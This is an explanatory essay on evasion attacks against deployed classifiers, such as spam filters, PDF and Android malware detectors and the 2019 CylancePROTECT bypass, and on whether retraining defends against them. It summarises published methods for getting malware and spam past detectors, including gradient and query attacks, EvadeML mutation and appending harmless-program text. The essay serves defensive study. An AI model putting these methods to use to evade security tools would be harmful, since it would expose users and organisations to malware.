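# Evasion attacks on deployed classifiers, and whether defenders need to retrain

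## How a deployed classifier is evaded, and what retraining means

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier mislabels it, while the input still does what the attacker wants. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a malware detector sorts files into malicious and harmless ones. Engineers train a classifier by collecting labelled examples and adjusting the program's numerical parameters until its answers mostly match the labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) explain in *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security, that once a model is in service, its parameters usually stay fixed while it classifies new inputs. An attacker who finds an input that gets through can therefore keep using it until the defender changes something.

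The obvious response to an evasion is retraining, which means fitting the classifier's parameters again on new or additional data. But retraining needs correctly labelled examples and can make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, and defenders often have something quicker to try. They therefore have to decide when an evasion warrants retraining.

### The attacker's problem

Most classifiers compute a score $g(x)$ for an input $x$ and compare it with a threshold $t$, blocking $x$ when $g(x) > t$. The defender chooses $t$. A lower threshold stops more malicious inputs but raises the false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier wrongly blocks. According to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), makers of malware detectors often set the threshold cautiously because harmless files are so common that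 even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms.

The attacker has an input $x$ that the classifier blocks, and wants a cheap variant $x'$ that passes:

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x') \le t \ \text{ and } x' \text{ keeps its function.}$$

Here $c(x, x')$ is the cost of the alteration, measured in effort or, for a spammer, in a less clear sales pitch. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) calls the solution the "minimum cost camouflage". In its model, the attacker does nothing if this cost exceeds the value of a success. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) instead fixes how far the attacker may move from the original input and looks for the lowest score within that distance. The paper's reason is that a small adjustment of the threshold stops an input that scores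 just below it, so a sensible attacker aims for a margin.

Suppose a simple spam filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks any message that scores above 1. "Free" has a weight of +2 and "pills" +3, while "meeting" has −1.5, "thesis" −2 and "agenda" −1 because these three words are more common in legitimate mail. The message "free pills" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer cannot drop "pills" without losing the sale, which makes the word a conserved feature, meaning one that an attacker cannot change on its own without breaking the malicious function. Instead, he adds harmless words to lower the score by at least 4 points. "Thesis" and "meeting" lower it by only 3.5, but adding "agenda" as well lowers it by 4.5, and the message passes with a score of 0.5.

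The defender now collects copies of the altered message, labels them as spam and retrains. The three harmless words have started appearing in spam, so their weights shrink to −0.5, −0.5 and −0.3. Suppose the other two weights stay the same.

| Message | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| free pills | 5, blocked | 5, blocked |
| free pills meeting thesis agenda | 0.5, passes | 3.7, blocked |
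| free meeting (a genuine message) | 0.5, passes | 1.5, blocked |

Retraining stopped the spam but also blocked somebody's invitation to a free meeting. Before retraining, the camouflaged spam and the genuine message had the same score, so no threshold could have stopped one and passed the other. Retraining gave them different scores, and the filter now blocks the invitation only because the threshold stayed at 1. A threshold of 2 would classify all three messages correctly, but it would also let through any other spam that scores between 1 and 2. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a comparable side effect in an experiment on a real filter, where the attack biased the filter towards calling mail spam and so raised its false positive rate.

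Research on evasion also began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described spammers who inserted innocent words and broke up incriminating ones with punctuation, and observed that the only remedy then in use was "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier". The same year, Wittel and Wu tested word-adding attacks on two filters in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, and in 2005 Lowd and Meek measured such attacks more systematically in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The method in the paper by Biggio and colleagues, which first appeared in 2013, also worked on non-linear models, including neural networks. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) treats it as a forerunner of the "adversarial examples" that Szegedy and colleagues reported in deep networks in 2013, which are inputs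 very similar to normal ones that cause the network to make mistakes. According to Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), the result on deep networks made the field popular. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% tested only neural networks.

### Four routes to an evasive input

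An attacker who has the model can compute how to change an input so that it evades detection. For the toy filter, with its five weights known, this takes only subtraction. For a model with thousands of features and a curved boundary, Biggio and colleagues use the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest, and take repeated steps the opposite way. They add a term that pulls the input towards known legitimate examples, since a model's score means little in regions where it had no training data. The attack takes very little computation. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy. A gradient attack that could shift each pixel by up to 15% of its range reduced accuracy to 32.47%, and at 30% it fell to 0.41%. Getting hold of the model is harder. Apruzzese and colleagues point out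 that most attackers cannot directly observe the models inside commercial systems, and some cannot even reach them.

An attacker who doesn't have the target model can train a substitute. Biggio and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the target's features and model type and can gather similar data, ideally labelled by the target. The attacker then builds an input that evades the substitute and, as *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes, uses it against the real system. An evasive input transfers if it also succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on. The attack takes data and training time, and the input may not transfer. That risk is considerable when the models differ. When Wittel and Wu added 100 common English words to a short spam message, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate mail. A second filter, CRM114, accepted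 none, however many words they added.

An attacker who knows less about the classifier can query the live system, though this takes more patience. A query is an input submitted to see how the classifier responds, and a bare verdict of "blocked" or "passed" is enough. The attacker looks for a message just on the spam side of the threshold. If adding a word moves it to the legitimate side, that word has a negative weight. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, proved that this kind of probing is efficient against linear classifiers. When the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close as he likes to the evasive input that requires the least change, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When features are either present or absent and every change counts equally, he can find an evasive input that needs at most twice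 the minimum number of changes. The proofs assume that he knows what the features are and that the system answers him, but defenders can restrict the answers. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, draws on Google's experience with abuse to recommend giving little feedback, delaying it and limiting how often anyone can test. He adds that such limits have fed a black market in accounts and internet addresses, which spammers buy to get around them. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" systems that give no usable answer, because users may not learn that a decision took place, let alone why.

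The remaining method is informed guessing, which requires no access to the classifier, only a sense of what the defender is likely to look for. In Bursztein's example, a spammer noticed that when the same attachment part appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. He added a hidden part at the front, filled with the names of reputable websites, so that the classifier would read it but the recipient wouldn't see it. He used no optimisation, and the evidence that Apruzzese and colleagues collect suggests that real attackers mostly work this way.

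An attacker who guesses which words to add to spam needs more of them than one who can query the filter. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past each one. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately from its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail, while the maximum entropy filter fits all the weights together. Guessing from public word lists, with no queries, took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Some 3,000 to 4,300 queries reduced these numbers to 59 and 20, and more than 60,000 queries reduced them to 29 and 9. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them.

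In that experiment, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but an attacker who could query it needed a much shorter list of words to evade it, because it put larger weights on individual words. The filters ran at a false positive rate of 10%, a high figure that Lowd and Meek attribute partly to mislabelled mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters became easier to evade, because a filter set to block less legitimate mail also lets spam through with fewer changes.

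Guessing can also fail outright. In their second experiment, Hummel and colleagues tried to evade a text-message spam filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model. They applied character swaps, stray spaces and a polite closing phrase to a handful of spam messages, but the filter didn't classify any of them as legitimate. They conclude that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is an image or a text, but the comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The image attack used the model's gradients and the text attack used a fixed list of edits, so the results may just as well differ because one attack computed its changes and the other guessed them.

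### Feature space and problem space

Email is easy for an attacker to modify, because adding a word changes only one number in the filter's sum. Most other objects are harder to modify. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real files, pages and messages, from the feature space, which contains the numbers a classifier computes from them. A function $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$. An attacker can work out which change $\delta$ to the features would lower the score, but he has to deliver a working file, and there is no general method for constructing a program that has a given set of features.

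The altered file must also meet four conditions, listed by Pierazzi and colleagues, that its feature values do not capture. The attacker must be able to make the alteration automatically; the file must still behave as intended; it must look plausible to a person who inspects it; and the alteration must survive any automatic clean-up before classification. Meeting these conditions requires further changes. For example, code that calls a new function also needs valid arguments and supporting libraries, which have features of their own. The attacker therefore ends up at $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ represents the side effects. These may raise or lower the score, and the attacker can seldom calculate them beforehand.

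From this set-up they prove that an evasive point in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for a real attack. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can also produce any feature change by altering the object, which is nearly true of pixels but far from true of programs. So an experiment that alters only feature vectors shows that a model has a weakness, but not that anyone can build the file that exploits it.

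If an attack depends on material that a clean-up step can strip out, the defender can defeat it without retraining the model. Pierazzi and colleagues observe that such brittle features are usually the first to change when somebody improves a model, and they count an attack as stronger if it doesn't rely on them. The hidden Gmail attachment seems brittle in this way. A filter that scored only what the recipient could see would have ignored the reputable websites without any change to its weights.

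### What "updating" covers

Defenders use "updating a classifier" to mean different things. The lightest response changes a threshold, a rule, a blocklist or the parser that reads the input. This is not retraining, because the model's parameters stay the same. Defenders can do this because, as Apruzzese and colleagues stress, the model is only one component of a larger system, and an input that matches a known signature may never reach it. In the toy example, a rule against any message containing both "pills" and "thesis" would block the camouflaged spam and let the invitation through, but it would fail once the spammer found another word to replace "thesis". A patch is any targeted change made in response to a known evasion, and it may or may not include retraining.

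Scheduled retraining happens at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. It is meant to keep up with concept drift, a change over time in the data that the classifier receives. Dalvi and colleagues warned early on that learning methods designed for drift do not solve the adversarial problem, because they do not account for changes in the data that depend on the classifier. Drift that attackers cause in response to the classifier is called adversarial drift, and they can respond to each new model in turn. Scheduled retraining also helps only if the evasive inputs enter the training data with the right label. If unrecognised spam is labelled as legitimate mail, the next version of the filter will treat words such as "pills" as weaker evidence of spam.

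At that point evasion begins to overlap with poisoning, which is a separate attack. An evasion attacker alters only the inputs he wants to get through and cannot change the training data. A poisoning attacker tampers with the training data to corrupt the next model. Bursztein reports at least four large attempts on Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked large amounts of spam as "not spam". A model that is never retrained is immune to this attack, but every retraining pipeline needs some protection against it.

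A defender who has caught evasive inputs can label them correctly and retrain on them. Lowd and Meek found this the only effective remedy among those they considered. Their attacks had cut the amount of spam blocked by between 62.5% and 99.9%. After retraining on 5,000 altered messages, which were duplicated to give them more weight, both filters performed within 1.5% of their original level under the same attacks. The test messages drew on the same lists of words as the training messages, so the result shows recovery from a known attack but gives little evidence of how the filters would handle a new one. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Testing this requires experiments that repeat the attack after each retraining, as researchers later did with PDF malware detectors.

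The effect of retraining also depends on which examples the defender adds. Wittel and Wu added to SpamBayes's training data the original spam message, without the common words used to disguise it. The filter still accepted 735 of 1,000 variants with 100 common words added, and all 1,000 with 200 added. They left open how training on the disguised variants would affect false positives.

Adversarial training does not wait for a real attack. The defender runs an attack algorithm against the current model and trains the next one on the inputs it produces. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) puts the aim in a single expression:

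$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $(x, y)$ for an input and its true label from the data $D$, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. $S$ is the set of alterations that the defender allows for. The inner part finds the alteration in $S$ that raises the loss most for each input. The outer part picks the parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. In practice, training alternates between a gradient attack, which finds approximate worst cases, and an ordinary training step, which adjusts the parameters to handle them. The theorem that would justify this alternation does not strictly apply to these networks, and the 2017 paper relies instead on experiments in which the worst-case loss falls steadily.

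This approach trains a model only against the alterations in $S$, because the maximum runs only over $S$. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) is therefore too generous in crediting it with producing models robust to any class of attack. If $S$ allows a spammer to add "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda", training will shrink those three weights before anyone has sent the camouflaged message, and the genuine invitation will suffer just as it did before. If $S$ leaves out misspellings, training won't help the filter against "p1lls". Certified defences, which prove that no alteration within a stated set can change the verdict, also depend on the choice of set.

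The toy filter shows that when an evasion makes retraining necessary and when retraining helps are separate questions. Retraining becomes necessary there if no change to the rules, threshold or parser will separate the camouflaged spam from genuine mail. It helps as long as the defender can notice the attack, label the messages and retrain faster than the spammer can find new words, and users will tolerate the invitations they lose. Nobody can settle this by inspecting the weights, because it depends on what the attacker does next and on whether the defender noticed the attack at all.

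## PDF malware detectors: automated evasion and repeated retraining

Lowd and Meek could only hope that a spam filter would retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Researchers studying malicious PDF files could test whether retraining could keep up with evasion, because they had a program that automatically produced working evasive files. They could retrain a detector on those files, run the program again and count how many files still evaded the detector.

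A PDF file consists of objects such as pages, images and scripts, which refer to one another and form a tree under a single root. A malicious PDF typically contains a script or another object that exploits a flaw in the victim's PDF reader. Malware authors became good at hiding scripts, so detector makers turned to features of the whole file.

### What PDFrate and Hidost measure

PDFrate, a detector from 2012, computes 202 features of a PDF file. According to *Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016), these include the counts, lengths and positions of the file's objects, along with details such as the author and creation date. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the training data and features. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious", usually with a threshold of 0.5. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*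 (2014) describes PDFrate's public online service, which returned an estimate of maliciousness for any PDF a user submitted.

Šrndić and Laskov introduced Hidost in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013). It uses only a file's structure and ignores scripts and other content. Each feature is a path from the root to an object, such as /Root/Pages, and is 1 if the path occurs in the file and 0 if it doesn't. The original version used 6,087 paths, each found in at least 1,000 of some 659,000 files. A support vector machine, a model that fits a boundary between two classes, then scores the file by how far it lies on the malicious side. Šrndić and Laskov designed Hidost to resist evasion and tested it with what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", which raised the number of malicious files it missed, out of 5,000, only from 28 to 30.

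Šrndić and Laskov (2016) later revised the detector to merge paths that mean the same thing, which left 961 features. In the experiments reported in *Hidost*, they reselected the features and retrained the detector once a week.

### EvadeML

Xu and colleagues built a program called EvadeML to simulate an attacker who has no inside knowledge of the detector. He has a malicious file that the detector blocks, called a seed, a stock of harmless PDFs, and a way to get a score for any file he submits. The program works in a loop:

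1. It makes copies of the seed and mutates them by deleting, inserting or replacing objects at random, with new material from the harmless PDFs.
2. It opens each variant in a vulnerable version of Adobe Reader inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and checks for the network activity that the original malware caused.
3. It gets the detector's score for each variant and computes a fitness value.
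4. It selects the fittest variants, replaces the broken ones and starts again, until a working variant passes or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds, called generations.

For PDFrate the fitness of a variant $v$ is

$$\text{fitness}(v) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - \text{score}(v) & \text{if } v \text{ is still malicious} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A variant with positive fitness has evaded the detector. The program also saves sequences of mutations that worked and tries them on the next seed. Because the attacker alters real files and discards those that no longer work, he never has to construct a file to match a given set of feature values, which is the usual difficulty in the problem space.

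PDFrate was 99.76% accurate on ordinary test files, and Hidost was 99.96% accurate. For every one of 500 seeds, EvadeML nevertheless found a variant that evaded PDFrate and one that evaded Hidost. In *Classifiers Under Attack*, a talk about the project, Evans (2016) said this took less than a week on one desktop computer.

The result against Hidost was somewhat overstated. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found a bug that had made EvadeML evaluate variants with the wrong feature values. After they fixed it, the attack failed against the original Hidost on 16% of their test seeds. The revised Hidost did worse, stopping the attack on only 2%.

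Xu and colleagues trace the weakness to features that happen to differ between malicious and harmless files in the training data but have nothing to do with the attack. For example, malware authors often leave a PDF's author field blank, but they could easily fill it in. Inserting one object was enough to evade PDFrate for 162 of the 500 seeds. Against Hidost, one sequence of 85 insertions and deletions succeeded on 198 seeds. Using a sandbox to detect broken malware made deletion practical. Earlier studies had often assumed that attackers could only insert material, because deleting it would break the malware.

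Xu and colleagues attacked open-source copies of the detectors, so no defender could have noticed the attacks. The copy of PDFrate was a re-implementation with the 135 features that its makers had documented. They also assumed that the operator would not adapt to the submitted files. The experiment therefore shows how easily the detectors could be evaded, but further experiments were needed to show how defenders would respond.

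### Hiding the score or changing the detector

A defender could return only verdicts, which takes less work than retraining and withholds the scores EvadeML relies on, but an attacker can search with verdicts too. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) presents such an attack on the same two detectors. In place of the score, it uses the number of random changes needed to alter the detector's verdict and the number needed to break the malware.

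A defender can also switch to a different detector. In a second version of the talk, Evans (2017) reported that only 2 of the 500 variants built to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost, while 387 of the 500 built to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate. The amount of alteration probably explains much of the difference. Adding a single object can change PDFrate's counts and positions while leaving most of the file's paths intact, whereas a long series of insertions and deletions that changes the paths will usually change the counts too. Switching from PDFrate to Hidost would therefore have stopped nearly all the existing evasive files, but switching from Hidost to PDFrate would have stopped fewer than a quarter. In either case, the attacker could run EvadeML again on the new detector.

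Evans also tested a deployed system, Gmail's attachment scanner. Without any search, a few lines of code that made the same trivial edits to every file got 179 of 380 malicious PDFs (47.1%) past it. Evans doesn't say in his talk whether Google noticed or changed anything.

### Retraining Hidost

Evans had already described a first attempt at retraining, with the revised version of Hidost, in the 2016 talk. When he added evasive variants to the training data, EvadeML's success rate fell from 100% to 49%, but the detector blocked 77% of a set of harmless files. When he also added new harmless files, the false positive rate returned to 0.0% and EvadeML's success rate to 100%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 99.83% for all three versions, so the usual test would not have revealed either problem.

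EvadeML took 614 generations to evade the original detector with all 500 seeds. By February 2017, Evans had retrained the detector on the evasive variants, attacked the new version, and retrained it again. Each round of retraining made evasion harder, but the false positive rate rose from 0.00 to 0.78 and then 0.85 on one set of harmless files, and from 0.00 to 0.30 and then 0.53 on another.

EvadeML disguises malware with objects taken from harmless PDFs. After training on thousands of these objects labeled "malicious", a classifier treats them as evidence of malware in harmless files too. This probably explains the false positives, just as it explains why the toy spam filter blocked an invitation to a free meeting. The set with the higher false positive rate, labeled "Genome" in the talk, appears to be the one that supplied EvadeML's material, which would fit this explanation.

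Evans then retrained on the evasive variants together with all the harmless files available to the attacker. This greatly improved on the earlier attempts, with an evasion rate of 0.11 and a false positive rate of 0.07, but a mail service that received 10,000 harmless PDFs a day would still block 700 of them. Evans also knew which harmless files the attacker was borrowing from, which a real defender would not know.

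### Retraining until the attack finds nothing new

Evans stopped after two rounds, which raises the question of when to stop. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, give a rule for this. Their algorithm, RAD, works with any classifier and any simulated attack:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. Run the attack on every malicious training example and collect the altered versions.
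3. Add each altered version that isn't already in the training data, with the label "malicious", and keep all those from earlier rounds.
4. Retrain and return to step 2. Stop when the attack produces nothing new.

The loop must end if there are only finitely many possible inputs, because every round except the last adds at least one new input. In the experiments, the loop took between 5 and 20 rounds to end.

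What the algorithm achieves depends on the attack. Let $A(\theta, x)$ be the attack's altered version of a malicious example $x$ when the classifier has parameters $\theta$. The defender would like to minimize the loss on harmless examples as they are and on malicious examples as the attacker will send them:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{i \text{ harmless}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{i \text{ malicious}} L(\theta, A(\theta, x_i), y_i) + \alpha \lVert\theta\rVert_p^p$$

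The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters. The whole expression is hard to minimize directly because the attacker's answer $A$ changes with $\theta$. Ordinary training on the enlarged data set minimizes an easier quantity, $T(\theta)$, which is the loss on a fixed list of examples plus the same penalty.

When the loop ends with parameters $\theta^*$, every $A(\theta^*, x_i)$ is already on that list. So $T(\theta^*)$ includes every term of $R(\theta^*)$, plus terms for the original malicious examples and the variants from earlier rounds, none of which can be negative. It follows that

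$$\min_\theta R(\theta) \;\le\; R(\theta^*) \;\le\; T(\theta^*).$$

The training loss is thus an upper bound on the loss that this attack can cause. The toy filter reaches this point after one retraining. If the spammer knows only its five words and cannot drop "pills", his lowest-scoring message is now "pills meeting thesis agenda". It scores 1.7, which is above the threshold of 1, so he cannot get a message past the filter until he learns a sixth word.

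Li and colleagues point out two limits to this guarantee. A real attacker may find better alterations than the simulated one, and the bound no longer holds if the defender later removes or down-weights the added examples to restore the original balance of the data. The bound also covers only the training examples, not future files. It can also be too high to be useful, because the loop ends when the attack produces nothing new, even if the classifier still accepts an old variant that it cannot separate from harmless files.

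Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, use the result to argue against the usual way of retraining. They call relearning the classifier after each evasion a "weak solution" because attackers adapt quickly and every round needs many new labels. They also expect little from training just once on simulated attacks. They propose instead to complete all the rounds before a real attacker starts. The theorem applies only "when it converges", and Evans's two rounds hadn't converged, so the theorem gives no assurance about them.

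### Conserved features

Tong and colleagues repeatedly retrained PDF malware detectors on evasive variants that EvadeML generated from 40 seeds, until it could find no new ones. They then tested each detector by running EvadeML on 100 other seeds. The original Hidost took ten rounds of retraining, and EvadeML easily evaded it again after each of the first few. Once retraining was finished, EvadeML failed on 96% of the test seeds.

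Because running malware in a sandbox is slow, they also tried a simulated attack in feature space. It searches for a feature vector $x'$ that minimizes $g(x') + \lambda\, c(x, x')$, where the score $g$ and the cost $c$ are as before and $\lambda$ is the weight on the cost. This attack can remove the features that make a file malicious, so a detector trained on its output learns to block combinations of features that no working malware would have.

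To remedy this, Tong and colleagues forbade changes to the conserved features. To find them, they deleted the objects of a malicious PDF one at a time and ran the rest in the sandbox. If the malware still worked, the object's path wasn't conserved. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file, tested again, and combined the results across seeds. Only 8 of the original Hidost's 6,087 features were conserved, including those for a script and for an action that runs when the file opens. Ordinary statistical selection, limited to 8 features, picked only 3 of these, because it selects features that differ between the classes, whether or not the malware needs them.

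The table gives the percentage of test seeds on which EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained in feature space | Same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16 | 96 | 62 | 87 |
| Hidost, 2016 version | 2 | 98 | 70 | 100 |
| PDFrate, numerical features | 2 | 96 | 100 | not defined |
| PDFrate, yes/no features | 100 | not needed | 100 | 100 |

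The last row shows a result that surprised Tong and colleagues. A version of PDFrate that recorded only whether each feature was zero, instead of its value, defeated EvadeML without any training on attacks.

Retraining on EvadeML is an excellent defence against EvadeML, but not against all of the five other attacks that Tong and colleagues tried. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose which harmless features to add, succeeded with every seed against most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML. It never succeeded against those trained in feature space with conserved features fixed. Tong and colleagues tested it only by changing feature vectors, although adding the corresponding objects to a file should be straightforward. Another attack exploited a bug in the PDFrate copy's feature extraction. It cut the robustness of the numerical version retrained on EvadeML from 96% to about 30%,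 while the yes/no version trained with conserved features fixed still stopped 98% of attacks.

These results differ because the two kinds of training cover different alterations. EvadeML supplies only the variants that its random search finds, and it stops at the first one that evades detection, so a detector can learn to block those variants and still miss others. The feature-space attack can change any feature for no more than a set penalty, so over several rounds it exposes many more of the features the detector wrongly relies on. Holding the conserved features fixed keeps the simulated files recognisably malicious, which gives the detector reliable features to learn from.

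A detector that used only the conserved features would not be good enough. It stopped EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware when its threshold was set to block 4% of harmless files. It also failed against the attack on PDFrate's bug, which hid the conserved features. The detector trained on all the features withstood that attack, and Tong and colleagues say they don't fully know why. Their approach had less success against reverse mimicry, which puts a malicious script into a harmless PDF, sometimes at a path that Hidost doesn't record. Changing the model's weights can't make up for a missing feature, and they suggest that detectors based on structure may be inherently hard to protect.

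Tong and colleagues found almost no loss of performance on ordinary files after retraining on EvadeML, whereas Evans found a very large loss. Tong and colleagues ran a longer loop with fewer seeds, and their version of Hidost was a support vector machine, while Evans's was a random forest. They also reported a different measure, the area under the curve, which stayed above 99.9%. It measures how well a detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones across all thresholds. A detector can rank files almost perfectly and still block many harmless ones if retraining has raised all the scores and the threshold hasn't changed. Evans's unchanged test accuracy shows that the choice of harmless files matters too. The two experiments don't settle how much retraining harms performance on ordinary files, and defenders who retrain should measure false positives at the threshold in use, on files from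 more than one source.

### REPLICANT: hardening against an attacker that learns

The strongest recent test of repeated retraining comes from Android malware. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) train an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. The attacker learns a policy, a rule for choosing the next step, that it can apply to malware it has never processed. EvadeML instead searches largely afresh for each file, with some help from saved mutations.

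At each step the policy either submits the app to the detector or modifies it by adding a fragment of code from a harmless app. The policy earns a large reward for evading the detector and loses one point for each modification or failed submission, so it learns to succeed with few of either. It trains on a substitute detector and then attacks the real one, which returns only a verdict. McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, drawn from seven detectors, three sets of features and two training periods. On average, 78.8% of the malware evaded the target within 20 queries, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier Android attack. When they ran the policy only on the substitute and then sent the finished apps to the target, 43.3% passed. Replacing a detector is therefore a better defence against files that are already finished than against an attacker who can query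 the replacement.

The researchers hardened each detector over 15 rounds. In every round they trained a new attacker with full access to the current detector, added every evasive app it produced during training to the detector's training data, and retrained the detector. With a fixed amount of attacker training, the number of new evasive apps fell sharply after five rounds. When they instead doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, it kept finding new evasions through all 15. The earlier drop therefore didn't show that the loop had converged, because the detector still had weaknesses that an attacker could find with more training.

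Detectors hardened on REPLICANT held up fairly well against new attackers using the same stock of code fragments. A REPLICANT attacker trained from scratch on the hardened detectors evaded them with 9.9% of the malware. APG, an older attack that adds whichever fragment lowers the score most, succeeded with 16.3%. Detectors hardened on APG instead let through 35.6% of APG's apps and 62.4% of REPLICANT's. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to APG's repeated use of a few effective fragments, whereas an attacker that is still learning tries many combinations. However, one of the seven detectors still let through 51.2% of APG's apps after hardening on REPLICANT.

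In the first month, hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 score on ordinary apps from 80.4 to 74.8. The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Over three years without updates, the hardened detectors scored slightly higher than the unhardened ones, at 29.5 against 26.7, but both scores are poor because the apps had changed so much. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps raised the hardened detectors' score to 47.9, but it also undid part of the hardening, and the original attackers' success rate rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of hardening to every monthly update reduced that success rate to 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0.

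That 0.6% is probably too favourable, because McFadden and colleagues trained those attackers before the updates and never let them adapt. The hardened detectors let through only 0.1% of the old attackers' apps, but detectors of the same kind let through 9.9% when the attacker could train on them.

McFadden and colleagues also tested what happens when the attacker acquires new code fragments. They hardened the detectors against half of the fragments, then gave the attacker more of the other half in stages. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% once it had the full set. They conclude that defenders must keep hardening their detectors as attackers' capabilities grow. Both of the hardening methods they compared draw on the defender's own stock of fragments. Training in feature space with conserved features fixed doesn't depend on such a stock, but whether it would have stayed effective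 for longer remains an open question.

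## The Cylance antivirus bypass of 2019, and how antivirus engines catch up

The attacks on PDF and Android detectors took place in laboratories, so no company had to respond to them. In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published a way to get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network. BlackBerry had bought the product's maker, Cylance, earlier that year for $1.4 billion.

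Traditional antivirus software identifies known malware by signatures, which are patterns of text or code, and its makers have to keep issuing new ones. Cylance claimed that its network could recognise new malware without these updates. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company retrained its models only about every six months.

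### Why one trick worked on many files

CylancePROTECT scored each program from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless, so here the attacker wants a high score. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how the firm's researchers took the product apart until they could run its scoring engine themselves. The engine converted a program into 7,000 features, which the network reduced to a single score. Many features depended on strings, which are pieces of readable text inside a program. The engine looked up each string in a large table, and every match changed some feature values.

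A separate mechanism could then overrule the network. *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wolff and Wallace, 2019), a patent assigned to Cylance, describes a method that treats each file as a point in space and finds clusters of harmless files that the model misclassifies as malicious. It draws a sphere around each cluster and counts any new file inside the sphere as harmless. This amounts to an allow-list for whole families of programs. Skylight's researchers guessed that Cylance had added the mechanism to remove false positives quickly without improving the network.

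The researchers considered disguising malware as a program on the allow-list, but decided this was unlikely to work because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. However, the list included the names of its entries, and one was a popular online game. They suspected that Cylance had later retrained the network to classify the game correctly, and that the network had learned to associate the game's text strongly with harmless programs. When they added text from the game to a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to +999.

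The same text worked on many files because it changed the features in much the same way whatever program it was attached to. The attacker therefore didn't have to search for a new disguise for each file, whereas EvadeML did for most of its PDFs. The malware kept all its conserved features, but the network gave the game's text more weight. The toy spam filter has this weakness too, since "thesis" lowers the score of any message by 2.

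If the researchers guessed correctly, retraining had created the weakness. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, came close to agreeing when he told Vice that in learning what good files look like, it was "entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". The next scheduled retraining would probably not have helped, because a network trained on the same files with the same labels would have learned again to treat the game's text as a sign of a safe file.

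### How often it worked

Skylight reported that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. The researchers then tried it on 384 malicious files from online collections. Adding the text once raised the average score from −920 to 630, and about 84% of the files evaded detection, according to Vice. Adding it several times raised the success rate to 88.54%, or 340 files.

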